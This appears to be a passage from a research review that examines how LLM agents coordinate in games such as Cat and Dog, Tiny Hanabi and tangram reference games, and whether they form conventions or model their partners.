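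The smaller open-weight models did worst in games where the two players have to choose different actions. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5 in these games, although they did well when the goal was to match. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that identical reasoning leads two copies of a model to the same action, which hurts them when their actions need to differ. GPT-5.6 Luna did not have this problem.

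These results do not show that the models used what they knew about their partner. Every model was told that it faced a copy of itself, so there is no comparison with games in which models weren't told this. The baseline is also the worst symmetric equilibrium in each game. Where one outcome has a higher payoff than the others, an agent can beat the baseline by aiming for that outcome, without thinking about who its partner is. This is harder in Cat and Dog because its two conventions have equal payoffs.

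### Do stronger models reason better about conventions?

Results so far are mixed on whether this problem disappears as models improve or spend longer reasoning. Hayler and colleagues measured how often three newer models, playing as Alice, removed the wall at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
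|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a lot and Grok 4.5 somewhat. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always signalled, whereas the older GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about three quarters of games.

More reasoning lowered the average score of the smaller GPT-5 mini from 3.2 at low effort to 0.9 at high effort, because the model became more likely to invent a shared convention and assume that its partner would follow it. Hayler and colleagues report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.4 have standard errors of about 1, so they show no clear trend.

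Google's models changed in the opposite direction to OpenAI's. Gemini 3 Pro had relied on the light, but in a later experiment its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned exactly 5 points in all 20 of its games as Alice, which is possible only by removing the wall. So a model's general ability is a poor predictor of whether it will assume a convention that its partner doesn't have.

### When shared meanings help

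Conventions that LLMs pick up from language can also help them coordinate. In the game Tiny Hanabi Fixed, each of two players holds a card numbered 1 or 2. The first plays A, B or C, and the second sees this move and responds with A, B or C. If both play B, they always score 8. They can score 10 if the first player uses A and C to show which card it holds, but A could stand for either card. A misunderstanding scores nothing, so signalling is better on average than playing B only if the second player reads the signal correctly more than 80% of the time.

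Reinforcement learning methods designed for zero-shot coordination can't use the meanings of the labels, so they score only 8. Code agents from five companies averaged 9.5 with each other. They had independently matched A with 1 and C with 2, following alphabetical and numerical order. Only about 3% of games between different companies' agents failed completely. The agents knew nothing about each other, but here they correctly assumed that others would find the same order obvious.

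Language helped text agents in Hint-Guess too. Two players hold cards with a number and a letter, such as 2B, and can see each other's hands. Only the hinter knows which card in the guesser's hand is the target. The hinter shows the guesser a card from its own hand, and the guesser has to pick the target. A card identical or similar to the target is an obvious hint, but some hands require an inference. If the guesser holds 1A and 2B and the hinter holds 1A and 3C, the hinter can show 3C to mean 2B, because it would have shown 1A to mean 1A.

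Four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, always gave the hint a person would give in three of the four kinds of situation, and did so 94% of the time in the hardest kind. The guesser has to consider what the hinter would have shown if the target had been different, which takes more than recognising a familiar card. But it doesn't need to know anything about this particular hinter, because people in general give hints this way.

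Even in Hint-Guess, agents sometimes used an elaborate code when a hint had an obvious meaning. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 hinted at 1C by showing 1C. Grok 4.1 Fast had a 1C in its hand, but it sorted both hands, found that 1C came second in Claude's, and guessed the second card in its own, which was 2A. Code agents routinely used codes like this and performed poorly at the game.

### When shared meanings get in the way

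Conventions based on order fail when agents use different orders. One game repeats Cat and Dog for ten rounds, with blue and red levers in place of the animals and a square and a circle in place of the light. Grok 4.1 Fast's and Gemini 3 Pro's programs both matched the first signal with the first lever. Grok's program followed the order of the prompt, which listed the square first, so it used the square for blue. Gemini's program put the names in alphabetical order, so it used the circle for blue. Code agents from different companies averaged about 25 points in this game, although they could have guaranteed 50 by revealing the correct lever in every round.

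Translation can cause the same problem. Alphabetically, "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. Two agents that read the same website in different languages could therefore apply the same rule and get opposite results.

A convention can also lead an agent away from the highest-scoring plan. In the original version of Tiny Hanabi, which has slightly different payoffs, the only plan that always earns 10 has the first player play A with card 2 and C with card 1. GPT-5.2 found this plan, but Claude Opus 4.5 proposed A for card 1 and B for card 2, which it called natural and memorable. That plan earns 9 on average if the partner understands it. Code agents from different companies averaged 6.5 in this version, so they would have done better by always playing B, which earns 8. This convention doesn't affect an RL method, which doesn't use alphabetical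 order.

Hayler and colleagues isolated this conflict in the Semantic Selection game, where two players need to choose the same lever. One lever pays 1.01, slightly more than any other, and a big red arrow marks a different one. Either lever would work as a focal point if both players used it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid most, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its runs, and other models switched between the two. Each choice is easy to defend, but an agent also needs to know which kind of reason its partner will act on, and it can't learn that from the game.

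One example comes from a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. Human players of the full game widely follow the "Good Touch" principle, which says that one should give hints only about cards that will be played later. GPT-5.2 had just picked up a red 1, and Gemini 3 Pro drew attention to it by telling GPT-5.2 which of its cards were 1s. The hint also covered a yellow 1 that was useless because the team had already played one. GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner would not hint at a useless card and played the yellow 1, which ended the game with a score of 0. An experienced human player might have interpreted the hint the same way. GPT-5.2 did reason about what its partner meant, but it relied on a familiar convention that its partner was not following.

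### Coordination-friendly definitions

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose coordination-friendly definitions, which are short statements of general principles that independent developers could agree to put in their agents' prompts. Unlike the explicit partner models that other researchers have given to agents, these definitions do not describe any particular partner. The hand-written version tells the agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. To identify such a convention, the agent checks whether a different signalling code would work equally well, or whether two interchangeable players could swap roles.

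The definition worked completely for text agents in Cat and Dog. When Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 were tested with it, all 16 combinations of Alice and Bob scored exactly 5 in every game. Without it, the averages ranged from −1 to 7. Showing the agents examples of good coordination in three other games was much less reliable. Some pairs still averaged −1, although each pair played only five games.

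The definition helped less in the other games. Across nine games, it reduced the rate of serious failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But these counts include two versions of the repeated lever game, in which the agents failed less often only because they stopped trying for high scores. In the simpler version, pairs of Grok agents averaged 95.8 out of 100 without the definition, and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 82.7. With the definition, both models scored exactly 50, because they revealed the lever in every round and never formed a code.

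The same caution caused deadlocks in Brittle Bridge, where two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn. One player has to go first, and which one is arbitrary. When Grok 4.1 Fast had the definition, its failure rate rose from 14% to 30% as each agent waited for the other. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the definition lowered code agents' average score with agents from other companies from 9.5 to 7.1, because it discouraged an arbitrary convention that nearly all the agents shared.

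Hayler and colleagues prefer too much caution to relying on conventions that may not exist. This is reasonable when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. It is less convincing in a long interaction, where agents can make a few early mistakes while establishing a code that works for the rest of it.

They also had an LLM search for better definitions. It repeatedly proposed changes, tested them on Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, and kept the versions that made independently written programs work together best. The resulting definition is about a third as long as the hand-written one. Agents following it should prefer actions that would make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. This wording fits the problem better, since an arbitrary convention can still be safe if almost everyone uses it. Grok 4.1 Fast, playing as a text agent, did better with this definition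 than with the hand-written one. Neither version improved scores in the reduced Hanabi game.

### Why do the agents assume a convention?

An agent may fail in Cat and Dog for at least two reasons. It may not notice that no convention exists, or it may notice but not work out that its partner could read the signal differently. Hayler and colleagues think that both contribute, but acknowledge that their experiments do not separate them. They also found that agents were strongly averse to giving up the 5 points needed to remove the wall.

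The failed game between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 seems to contain one error of each kind. Gemini wrote that neither convention was better but signalled anyway, while GPT-5.2 took for granted that one was natural. But a written explanation may not reflect what produced the action. Hayler and colleagues found that the hidden reasoning of some open-weight models closely matched the explanations the models gave. They took this as a sign that the explanations were faithful, but it shows only that the two texts agree.

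The success of the definitions doesn't settle the question either, because they might help agents notice that a convention is missing or just make the safe option more attractive, as the results in the repeated game suggest. A more direct test would ask Alice for her estimate of p before she acts. An answer of 95% would mean she hadn't noticed that the convention was missing. If she said 50% and still signalled, she would have estimated p correctly but failed to act on it.

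### Named and anonymous games

In the experiments so far, agents recognised conventions within a game. They might also recognise the game itself and recall its standard solution. This would be hard to detect with famous games such as the prisoner's dilemma, whose solutions appear in many textbooks.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B on newly generated payoff tables with no names attached. The games were zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The best strategy in such games is often to choose at random with particular probabilities, as in rock-paper-scissors. The model had to state these probabilities for both players.

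The score depends on how much the players could gain by departing from the model's answer. If A is the table of payoffs to the player who picks the row, and **p** and **q** are the probabilities that the model gives for the rows and columns, this amount is

maxᵢ (A**q**)ᵢ − minⱼ (**p**ᵀA)ⱼ

The first term is the most the row player could earn against **q**. The second is the least the column player could limit the row player to against **p**. The difference is zero at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. Nie and colleagues divide the difference by twice the range of payoffs and count an answer as a success if the result is below 0.10.

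In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If both choose at random with equal probability, the result is 0. If both always show heads, the first term is 1 and the second is −1, so the result is 2/4, or 0.5, a clear failure.

The table shows the percentage of games in which the best of four attempts succeeded. The last three rows are for comparison.

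| Method | 2×2 games | 3×3 games | 5×5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34 | 18 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with three worked examples | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Equal probabilities for every action | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| The action whose worst outcome is least bad | 72 | 74 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on solved 2×2 and 3×3 games | 100 | 97 | 61 |

Nie and colleagues report that the untrained model had perfect accuracy on textbook games, and conclude that it looked up the answers. Its low scores on anonymous games support this conclusion, particularly because a simple rule for avoiding the worst outcome did about twice as well as the model on the smallest games. They suggest that the worked examples did harm because the model tried to match each new game to an example instead of calculating the answer. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly.

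The comparison between named and anonymous games is limited because the paper has no table of results for the named games, and newly generated games may be harder. A cleaner test would give agents the same payoffs with and without the familiar name. Formatting may also have affected the scores. The larger Qwen3-32B gave an answer in the required form only 8% of the time, so its near-zero score is weak evidence about its reasoning.

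The study also provides little evidence about coordination. Most of it concerns one small model, and players in a zero-sum game have nothing to coordinate on. The model wrote both players' strategies, so it had no partner to think about. The study does show that success on well-known games is poor evidence of strategic reasoning, and that further training can teach a small model a method that works beyond the sizes it was trained on.

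Other models do better with unfamiliar games when they only have to choose an action. *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, 2026) tested four open-weight models on all 144 games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. The models chose the action that game theory recommends in 71% to 89% of cases, far more often than chance would explain. This is also hard to explain by recall of famous games alone, because few of the 144 are famous.

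Three of the models, two versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, mostly picked the action that would earn more against an opponent who chose at random. This takes some calculation but ignores the other player's preferences. The reasoning model GPT-OSS behaved more like a player who expects the opponent to make that calculation. In the 18 games with two equilibria, where the players have to coordinate, the three simpler models succeeded in 17–33% of pairings, GPT-OSS in 44–56% and people in 47–53%. Simple calculation can therefore look like strategic skill in many games but fail in those that depend on anticipating a partner. Ferraz and colleagues caution that these are descriptions of behaviour, and that GPT-OSS did not necessarily reason more deeply internally.

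### The tournament evidence against mere recall

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) argue that LLMs do reason about their opponents. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them with ten classic computer strategies alongside models from OpenAI and Google. After each phase, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round, depending on the tournament. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and, in the last tournament, Claude 3 Haiku. They made 31,949 moves and wrote a short explanation before each one.

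Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other LLMs label a tenth of the explanations. By the labels on which both agreed, about three quarters of the explanations showed the agent modelling its opponent. But the two LLMs applied different standards. One counted only explanations that included a guess about the opponent's strategy, such as "they seem to be playing tit-for-tat". The other counted any reaction to what the opponent had done, such as cooperating because the opponent had just cooperated. On the ladder of dependence on the partner, the stricter standard requires an agent that sorts partners into types, while the looser one also includes an agent that reacts to the last move.

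One of Payne and Alloui-Cros's three arguments against memorisation is that the models faced situations they could not have seen in training, including matches with other LLMs, random opponents and uncertain endings. This argument rules out memorised matches but not memorised strategies. Tit-for-tat, which presumably appears in every LLM's training data, can be applied after any sequence of moves, even a new one.

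The models played differently although they had probably read the same literature. When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 2.2% of its moves and GPT-4o-mini on 95.7%. This gap rules out the possibility that the models all recalled the same standard answer, but they could have learned different habits from the same texts. The gap also reflects how they responded to the length of the game, which is part of the task and is the same whoever the opponent is.

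Gemini's rare exceptions suggest that recall still mattered. In one match it calculated that the game would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure was about 1.3. It then cited tit-for-tat's success in repeated prisoner's dilemmas as a reason to cooperate. Payne and Alloui-Cros see the miscalculation as a sign that the reasoning shaped the move. That seems plausible, and if so, Gemini's recall of the literature on tit-for-tat also shaped the move.

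Their strongest argument is that the models changed their explanations as they noticed patterns in an opponent's play. A Gemini model facing a strategy that alternates between cooperating and defecting spotted the pattern, correctly predicted that the opponent would defect next, and defected. A general script could not have produced this prediction about a particular opponent. However, the opponent ignored the model's moves, so defecting was the best choice with or without the prediction.

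The link between explanations and moves is also less informative than it seems. After an opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when they modelled the opponent in their explanation and never when they didn't. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that thinking about the opponent made retaliation possible. But the models gave only about 23 explanations that didn't model the opponent, and it is difficult to explain a retaliation without mentioning what the opponent did. Gemini models retaliated 85% of the time even when they didn't model the opponent in their explanations.

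A simple reactive rule accounts for much of the play. In the tournament with the newer models and a 10% chance of ending, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 99% of the time after both players had cooperated. It cooperated only 3% of the time after the opponent alone had defected, 20% after Gemini alone had defected, and 8% after both had. This is close to a classic strategy called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the first defection and then never again. A player like this will cooperate more with cooperative opponents than with hostile ones, and may seem to adapt to each one. Gemini's cooperation rate rose from 85% to 93% in the tournament made up mostly of LLMs, which were unusually cooperative.

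These figures group moves only by the outcome of the previous round, so they can't show whether the models used information from earlier rounds. The match records would allow the stricter comparison described above, between opponents with the same last move but different histories.

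## Do agents develop anything specific to one partner?

People who work together for a while often develop names for things that an outsider would not understand. Unlike the conventions agents bring from training, these names have to come from the partners' shared history. Researchers usually look for them with repeated reference games, in which one player describes a picture, the other has to pick it out from several, and the same pictures recur over many rounds.

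### How two people settle on a name

In *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), eight pairs of students played a game with twelve tangrams, abstract figures built from seven simple shapes. A screen separated the partners. One, the director, had the figures in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to arrange an identical set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they played six times, with a new order each time.

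One director first described a figure as someone ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but by the fourth trial called it just "the ice skater". Directors averaged 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, and their average number of turns fell from 3.7 to about one. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argued that a speaker only proposes a name, which the listener then accepts or queries, and that both try to keep their joint effort low.

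The way descriptions shortened within a trial supports their account. On the first trial, descriptions became about 4.6 words shorter with each figure placed, but on the sixth the drop was only 0.4 words per figure. Having fewer figures left to confuse doesn't explain this difference, because the number left fell just as quickly on both trials. By the sixth trial, the players were relying on names they had already accepted.

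In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called such an agreement a conceptual pact. It is a temporary, flexible agreement between two people to see an object in a particular way. A pact is a convention on a very small scale, since "the dancer" might have worked as well as "the ice skater". (Some researchers reserve the word "convention" for the usage of a whole community.)

### Pairs that never met

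*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* compares 42 human pairs from an existing collection of recorded games with 45 pairs of agents running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. Each pair plays on a board of 20 tangram pieces in various colours and sizes. An informant can see which piece is the target, and a guesser has to find it. A correct guess earns a point and the players swap roles. A wrong guess loses two points and the round continues.

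The agents could not click on a piece, so each piece had a random two-letter label. They were not allowed to mention these labels until the program asked for an answer. Their instructions closely followed those given to the human participants and did not ask for short descriptions. The agents kept a full record of earlier messages and boards.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds played | 3,288 | 905 |
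| Successful rounds | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Turns per success, first 20 rounds | 3.93 | 2.03 |
| Turns per success, whole session | 2.56 | 2.03 |
| Informant's words, first time a piece is the target | 29.0 | 71.7 |
| Informant's words, second time | 15.3 | 69.1 |

People needed fewer turns and fewer words as they went on. The agents needed few turns from the start because their first descriptions of the pieces were already very detailed, and the descriptions stayed almost the same length.

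The agents' failures came late in their sessions, which the paper takes as a sign that they made poor use of their shared history. The rules of the experiment suggest a simpler explanation. A wrong guess only prolonged a round, but a leaked label ended the session. All 45 sessions ended with a leak, and exactly 45 rounds failed. If these are the same rounds, each pair's only failure had to come in its final round.

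Long descriptions alone do not show that the agents lacked pacts, so the researchers also built pseudo-dyads, which are artificial pairs with no shared history. They matched each round from one real pair with a round from another. Both rounds had the same target (the same outline for people, exactly the same piece for agents), and their positions in the two sessions differed by at most two rounds.

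Where possible, the procedure also chose rounds with a similar number of turns and the same outcome. It ignored the outcome for only 12 of the 238 agent rounds and one of the 204 human rounds. This produced 20 artificial pairs of agents and 21 artificial pairs of humans.

The researchers then looked for expressions that both members of a pair used, treating close variants such as "angular shape" and "angled form" as the same expression. For each pair, real or artificial, they counted how many turns contained at least one shared expression. If a pair's shared words come from its history, real pairs should have more of these turns than artificial pairs.

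Among people, about one turn in five contained a shared expression in real pairs, and the odds of this (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 6.85 times as high as in artificial pairs. Among agents, an average of 97.9% of turns contained one in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial pairs. The odds ratio was 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.61, so there was no clear difference. Agents that had never exchanged a message shared about as much vocabulary as agents that had played together. The paper concludes that the agents coordinated without conceptual pacts.

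### How much the artificial pairs can show

The main difficulty is that agents scored close to the maximum in both conditions. Their turns averaged about 59 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 7 for people, and a turn counted if it contained even one shared expression. If 98% of turns in artificial pairs contain a shared expression, an effect as large as the one in people would raise the figure only to 99.7%. The confidence interval makes an effect of that size unlikely, but the test could easily miss a small one.

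A second measure, which tracks how often shared expressions recur over a session, has more room to vary. Real agent pairs scored slightly higher on it than artificial pairs in the middle rounds, which the paper describes as a marginal contribution from history. The evidence therefore suggests that agents do develop something specific to one partner, though very little.

Another objection is that the agents faced no penalty for long messages. The researchers reply that they wanted to see whether human-like adaptation appears under human-like instructions, and those instructions set no limit on length. They concede that the lack of a penalty may explain why the descriptions stayed long, but argue that it cannot explain why real and artificial pairs overlapped equally. This argument is less convincing because the long descriptions also pushed overlap to its maximum, so the effects of the missing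 penalty and the ceiling on overlap are hard to separate.

The agents also had fewer chances to form pacts. Because of the leaked labels, a piece was the target only 1.72 times per session on average, compared with 3.93 times for people. The researchers point out that people had already cut their descriptions by 47% the second time a piece came up, while agents had cut theirs by only 4%. Having fewer repetitions therefore doesn't explain why agents didn't form pacts almost at once, as people do, but agents might still form them more slowly.

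All the agents were copies of GPT-5, so the comparison with artificial pairs rests on one model. Of the three models the researchers tried, only GPT-5 could both read the board and mostly keep the labels secret. They also cite *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024), in which several older models failed to shorten their messages, which suggests the wordiness is not peculiar to GPT-5.

The human ratio of 6.85 probably overstates how much people's shared words depend on their partner. Real human pairs played 78 rounds on average, while the artificial ones had fewer than 10. In a longer record, two speakers have more chances to use the same expression, and every expression they share can then count in any of their turns. Cutting the real sessions to the length of the artificial ones would give a fairer figure.

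### Two copies learn, but a person and a model struggle

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) also tested GPT-5 but reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their pairs played 50 rounds with ten human-like tangrams, each of which came up once in every block of ten rounds. In each round, the director sent one description and the matcher chose a figure. Both then saw the intended figure and the matcher's choice, and they swapped roles for the next round. People did not know whether their partner was human.

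| | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% | 58 to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 at the end |

Jones and colleagues also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the wording of a description overlapped with the pair's previous description of the same figure. The overlap rose from 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs, and the copies of GPT-5 finished at about twice the final human score. Mixed pairs reached only 0.3.

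The copies' large improvement had to come from the record of play, since a fixed way of describing figures cannot explain it. The record plausibly helped because, after the first block, it contains a description of every figure and shows which figure each one meant. A matcher can compare the new description with the old ones, and a director can help by repeating what worked. The agents did repeat themselves more after a success than after a failure, except when GPT-5 was describing figures to a person.

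That does use shared history, but it doesn't require much of a partner model. An agent can follow the rule "keep the description if it worked" by reacting to the last outcome, like the last-move agent in the restaurant game.

Jones and colleagues suggest that copies of a model do well together because they interpret the figures in the same way, while people and models interpret them differently. The descriptions fit this idea. Human pairs relied mainly on analogies, such as "the ice skater", in 68% of their descriptions. Pairs of GPT-5 agents did so in 5%, and the rest of their descriptions were wholly or partly geometric. In games between a person and GPT-5, the person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not use.

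In the first block, pairs of copies were hardly more accurate than mixed pairs, which complicates this explanation. If two copies simply saw the figures alike, they should have understood each other better from the start. They seem instead to have learned from the record in a similar way.

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. In mixed pairs, messages became about as short as those between people, and accuracy improved slightly. Overlap did not improve reliably, and both accuracy and overlap stayed well below those of human pairs. So GPT-5's long messages were at most part of the problem. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt achieved high accuracy and overlap while using short names, but this result came from the games the researchers had used to develop the prompt.

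### Do the studies conflict?

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* and Jones and colleagues both found that GPT-5's descriptions hardly shrink unless someone asks for shorter ones. They disagree about whether the agents' shared history had any other effect, but their tasks differed a great deal. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, colour helped to identify the pieces, the guesser could ask questions, and the agents did well from the beginning, so shared history could add little. In Jones and colleagues' game, by contrast, the matcher had one description and one guess, and nearly half of the first guesses were wrong.

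The measures also test different things. Artificial pairs can show whether a name is peculiar to one pair, which is not quite the same as whether the pair needed its history to agree on it. Suppose that two pairs of GPT-5 agents each try several names for a shape, and that each pair learns from its own mistakes to call it "the crown". Each pair has used its history, but an artificial pair spliced from the two would share the name as well, so the test would show nothing specific to either. This matters less with people, because different pairs tend to settle on different names.

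Jones and colleagues built no artificial pairs. They showed that wording became stable within a pair, but other pairs of GPT-5 agents may have ended up with much the same wording, so the two studies are compatible. GPT-5 agents can learn from a shared record what a description refers to without developing a private vocabulary.

A sharper conflict comes from *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, in which Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used pictures of baskets and kept the same director throughout. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% in four rounds, while pairs of GPT-5.2 agents, with reasoning switched off, fell from 92% to 77% and kept giving long descriptions. Pairs of models from different companies did worse. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro got only half of the baskets right by the fourth round, whichever of them was directing, and GPT-5.2 and Claude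 Opus 4.5 never exceeded 62.5%. But the researchers ran each of these mixed combinations at most twice.

Members of both teams then investigated the difference together in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). They ran 40 sessions of the basket game with GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.5. Half the sessions used a prompt from the earlier basket study that told the director to be concise but informative. The other half used a prompt, adapted from Jones and colleagues' second experiment, that required one- or two-word descriptions in later rounds.

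Both models stayed wordy under the mild prompt, with GPT-5.2 using about 1,250 words per round and GPT-5.5 about 710. The forceful prompt cut these counts to roughly 465 and 173. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 settled on labels such as "bunny red eye", repeated them exactly and was still 97.5% accurate in the last round. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 92.5%, and some of its shortened labels may have fitted more than one basket.

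The choice of prompt therefore explains why one set of agents used short names and the other didn't. The instruction to be brief may not be the only cause, since the two prompts also differed in their output format and in their instructions for how agents should interact. Either way, an agent that shortens its descriptions because it was instructed to hasn't necessarily worked out what its partner can now understand.

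The falling accuracy is more likely due to memory than to the prompt, since accuracy in the joint study was high under both prompts. The original basket study showed each round's picture once and then removed it, so an agent could reread old descriptions but could no longer see what they described. Partners would be unlikely to form a pact about a basket that one of them can no longer see. The joint study kept the earlier pictures in the record, but it also changed some other details, and nobody has tested the effect of keeping the pictures separately.

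### When words have a price

People have a reason to shorten their descriptions, because talking and listening take effort. A model in *From partners to populations* (2021) shows how this leads to short names. The speaker weighs how informative a message is against how much it costs to produce. In a simplified version, a message is worth

value = chance of being understood − cost per word × number of words

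Suppose a speaker scores 1 point when the listener understands and loses 0.02 for each word. A 15-word description that the listener will understand 95% of the time scores an average of 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. On first hearing, the listener might understand "ice skater" only 60% of the time, for an average of 0.56, so the speaker uses the long description. Each success makes the listener more likely to understand the short name. Once that chance passes 69%, the short name is the better choice, and at 95% it scores an average of 0.91.

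According to *Talk Less, Interact Better*, the basic reason models don't shorten their messages is that they face no penalty for length. Without that penalty, a long description works better at first, and a short one can at best come to work equally well. A speaker therefore has no reason to switch to the short one, however well it understands its partner.

Training can lead agents to form conventions with a partner. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, on simulated games with another model. At each turn, the speaker produced four descriptions of the target and the listener guessed from each one. The training then favoured the shortest description that had worked over any that were longer or had failed. Because it compared only descriptions from the same turn, it never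 directly rewarded the speaker for using fewer words than last time.

The trained speaker nevertheless shortened its messages over a game with human listeners. With photographs, messages became 41% shorter while success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this speaker than to models without the training.

The speaker had to be rewarded for both success and brevity. When Vaduguru and colleagues trained a speaker only to succeed, it used 7% more words by the end of a game. An LLM listener guessed at close to chance when the speaker was trained only to be brief. This is good evidence that models stay wordy more because they lack an incentive to be brief than because they lack the ability.

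A model can also learn to shorten its messages by imitation. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, took examples from 2,000 television scripts in which a character mentions something in full and later refers to it more briefly. They trained two small models, Gemma and Llama, to prefer the full form for the first mention and the brief form for later ones. In a word-guessing game that was not part of the training, Gemma's messages became 26% shorter and Llama's 14%.

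People still did much better, ending with messages of about 17 characters, compared with Gemma's 31. But the human figure excludes 35.5% of the 200 human speakers, who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they had misread the instructions. Vaduguru and colleagues also found some human speakers who never settled on short names, so not every human pair forms pacts.

Neither kind of training necessarily produces a partner model. A speaker that trims every repeated description, whatever the listener does, would show the same decline in length. To tell this habit from a pact with the listener, one could edit the record so that the listener misunderstood the short name, while keeping the number of repetitions the same. A speaker with a pact should then go back to a fuller description, while one that trims by habit should keep trimming. Hua and colleagues mention such returns to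 longer descriptions as a subject for future work.

Another way to test this is to switch partners, which is more revealing if the speakers also change the names they use. In 2002, Dale Barr and Boaz Keysar found that people were no slower to find an object when a new speaker used a name they had established with someone else, but an old name is easy to understand whoever says it. *When conceptual pacts are broken* describes an experiment that varied both the speaker and the name. After a listener had got used to a name such as "the shiny cylinder", either the original speaker or a new one used that name or a different one, "the silver pipe". A listener who has a pact with the original speaker has a reason to be puzzled when that speaker changes the name, but no reason to expect a new speaker to know the old one. The same four combinations would be easy to set up for LLM agents, since the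 tester can switch speakers by changing the speaker label in the record.

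## When agents predict a partner correctly, do they act on it?

Two early sets of experiments found a belief-action gap, in which LLMs could predict a very simple partner's next move but did not use the prediction when choosing their own.

### GPT-4 and the partner that took turns

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 play ten-round games with other LLMs and with simple programs. One game was Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which a couple want to go out together but one prefers football and the other ballet. The prompt called the options J and F. If both players chose J, GPT-4 got 10 points and its partner got 7. If both chose F, the scores were reversed. If they chose differently, neither got any points.

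People who play this game repeatedly often settle into taking turns, so the researchers wrote a program that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds, so their choices matched in five. It kept to that option just as consistently when the researchers renamed the options or presented the game as a cooking competition.

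When asked, GPT-4 correctly predicted its partner's next move from round 5 onwards as a player, and from round 3 as an outside observer. It began to take turns when the researchers had it predict its partner's move before each choice, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting.

| | Rounds 1–10 | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's choices | J F J F J F J F J F | |
| GPT-4 | J J J J J J J J J J | 50 |
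| GPT-4, predicting first | J J J J J F J F J F | 71 |
| Best response | J F J F J F J F J F | 85 |

GPT-4 chose J, its favourite, even in the tenth round, although it could predict that its partner would choose F. In earlier rounds, one could defend this choice as bargaining, since holding out for a favourite is reasonable with a partner that might give in. That defence doesn't cover the tenth round, because the prompt specified ten rounds and there were no later ones in which holding out could help.

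The other well-known result from these experiments is weaker evidence of a gap between prediction and action. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player 0. One partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine, which earned it 90 points. Cooperating from round 2 onward would have earned only 72, so its defection is weak evidence that it failed to notice the partner had changed. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what this partner would do, it defected in every round, which is the best response and earns 95.

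GPT-4 did forgive when told in the prompt that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. It cooperated again from round 3, which would give it 74 points by the end and raise the pair's total from 100 to 148. The hint made GPT-4 more generous without making it better at responding to this partner.

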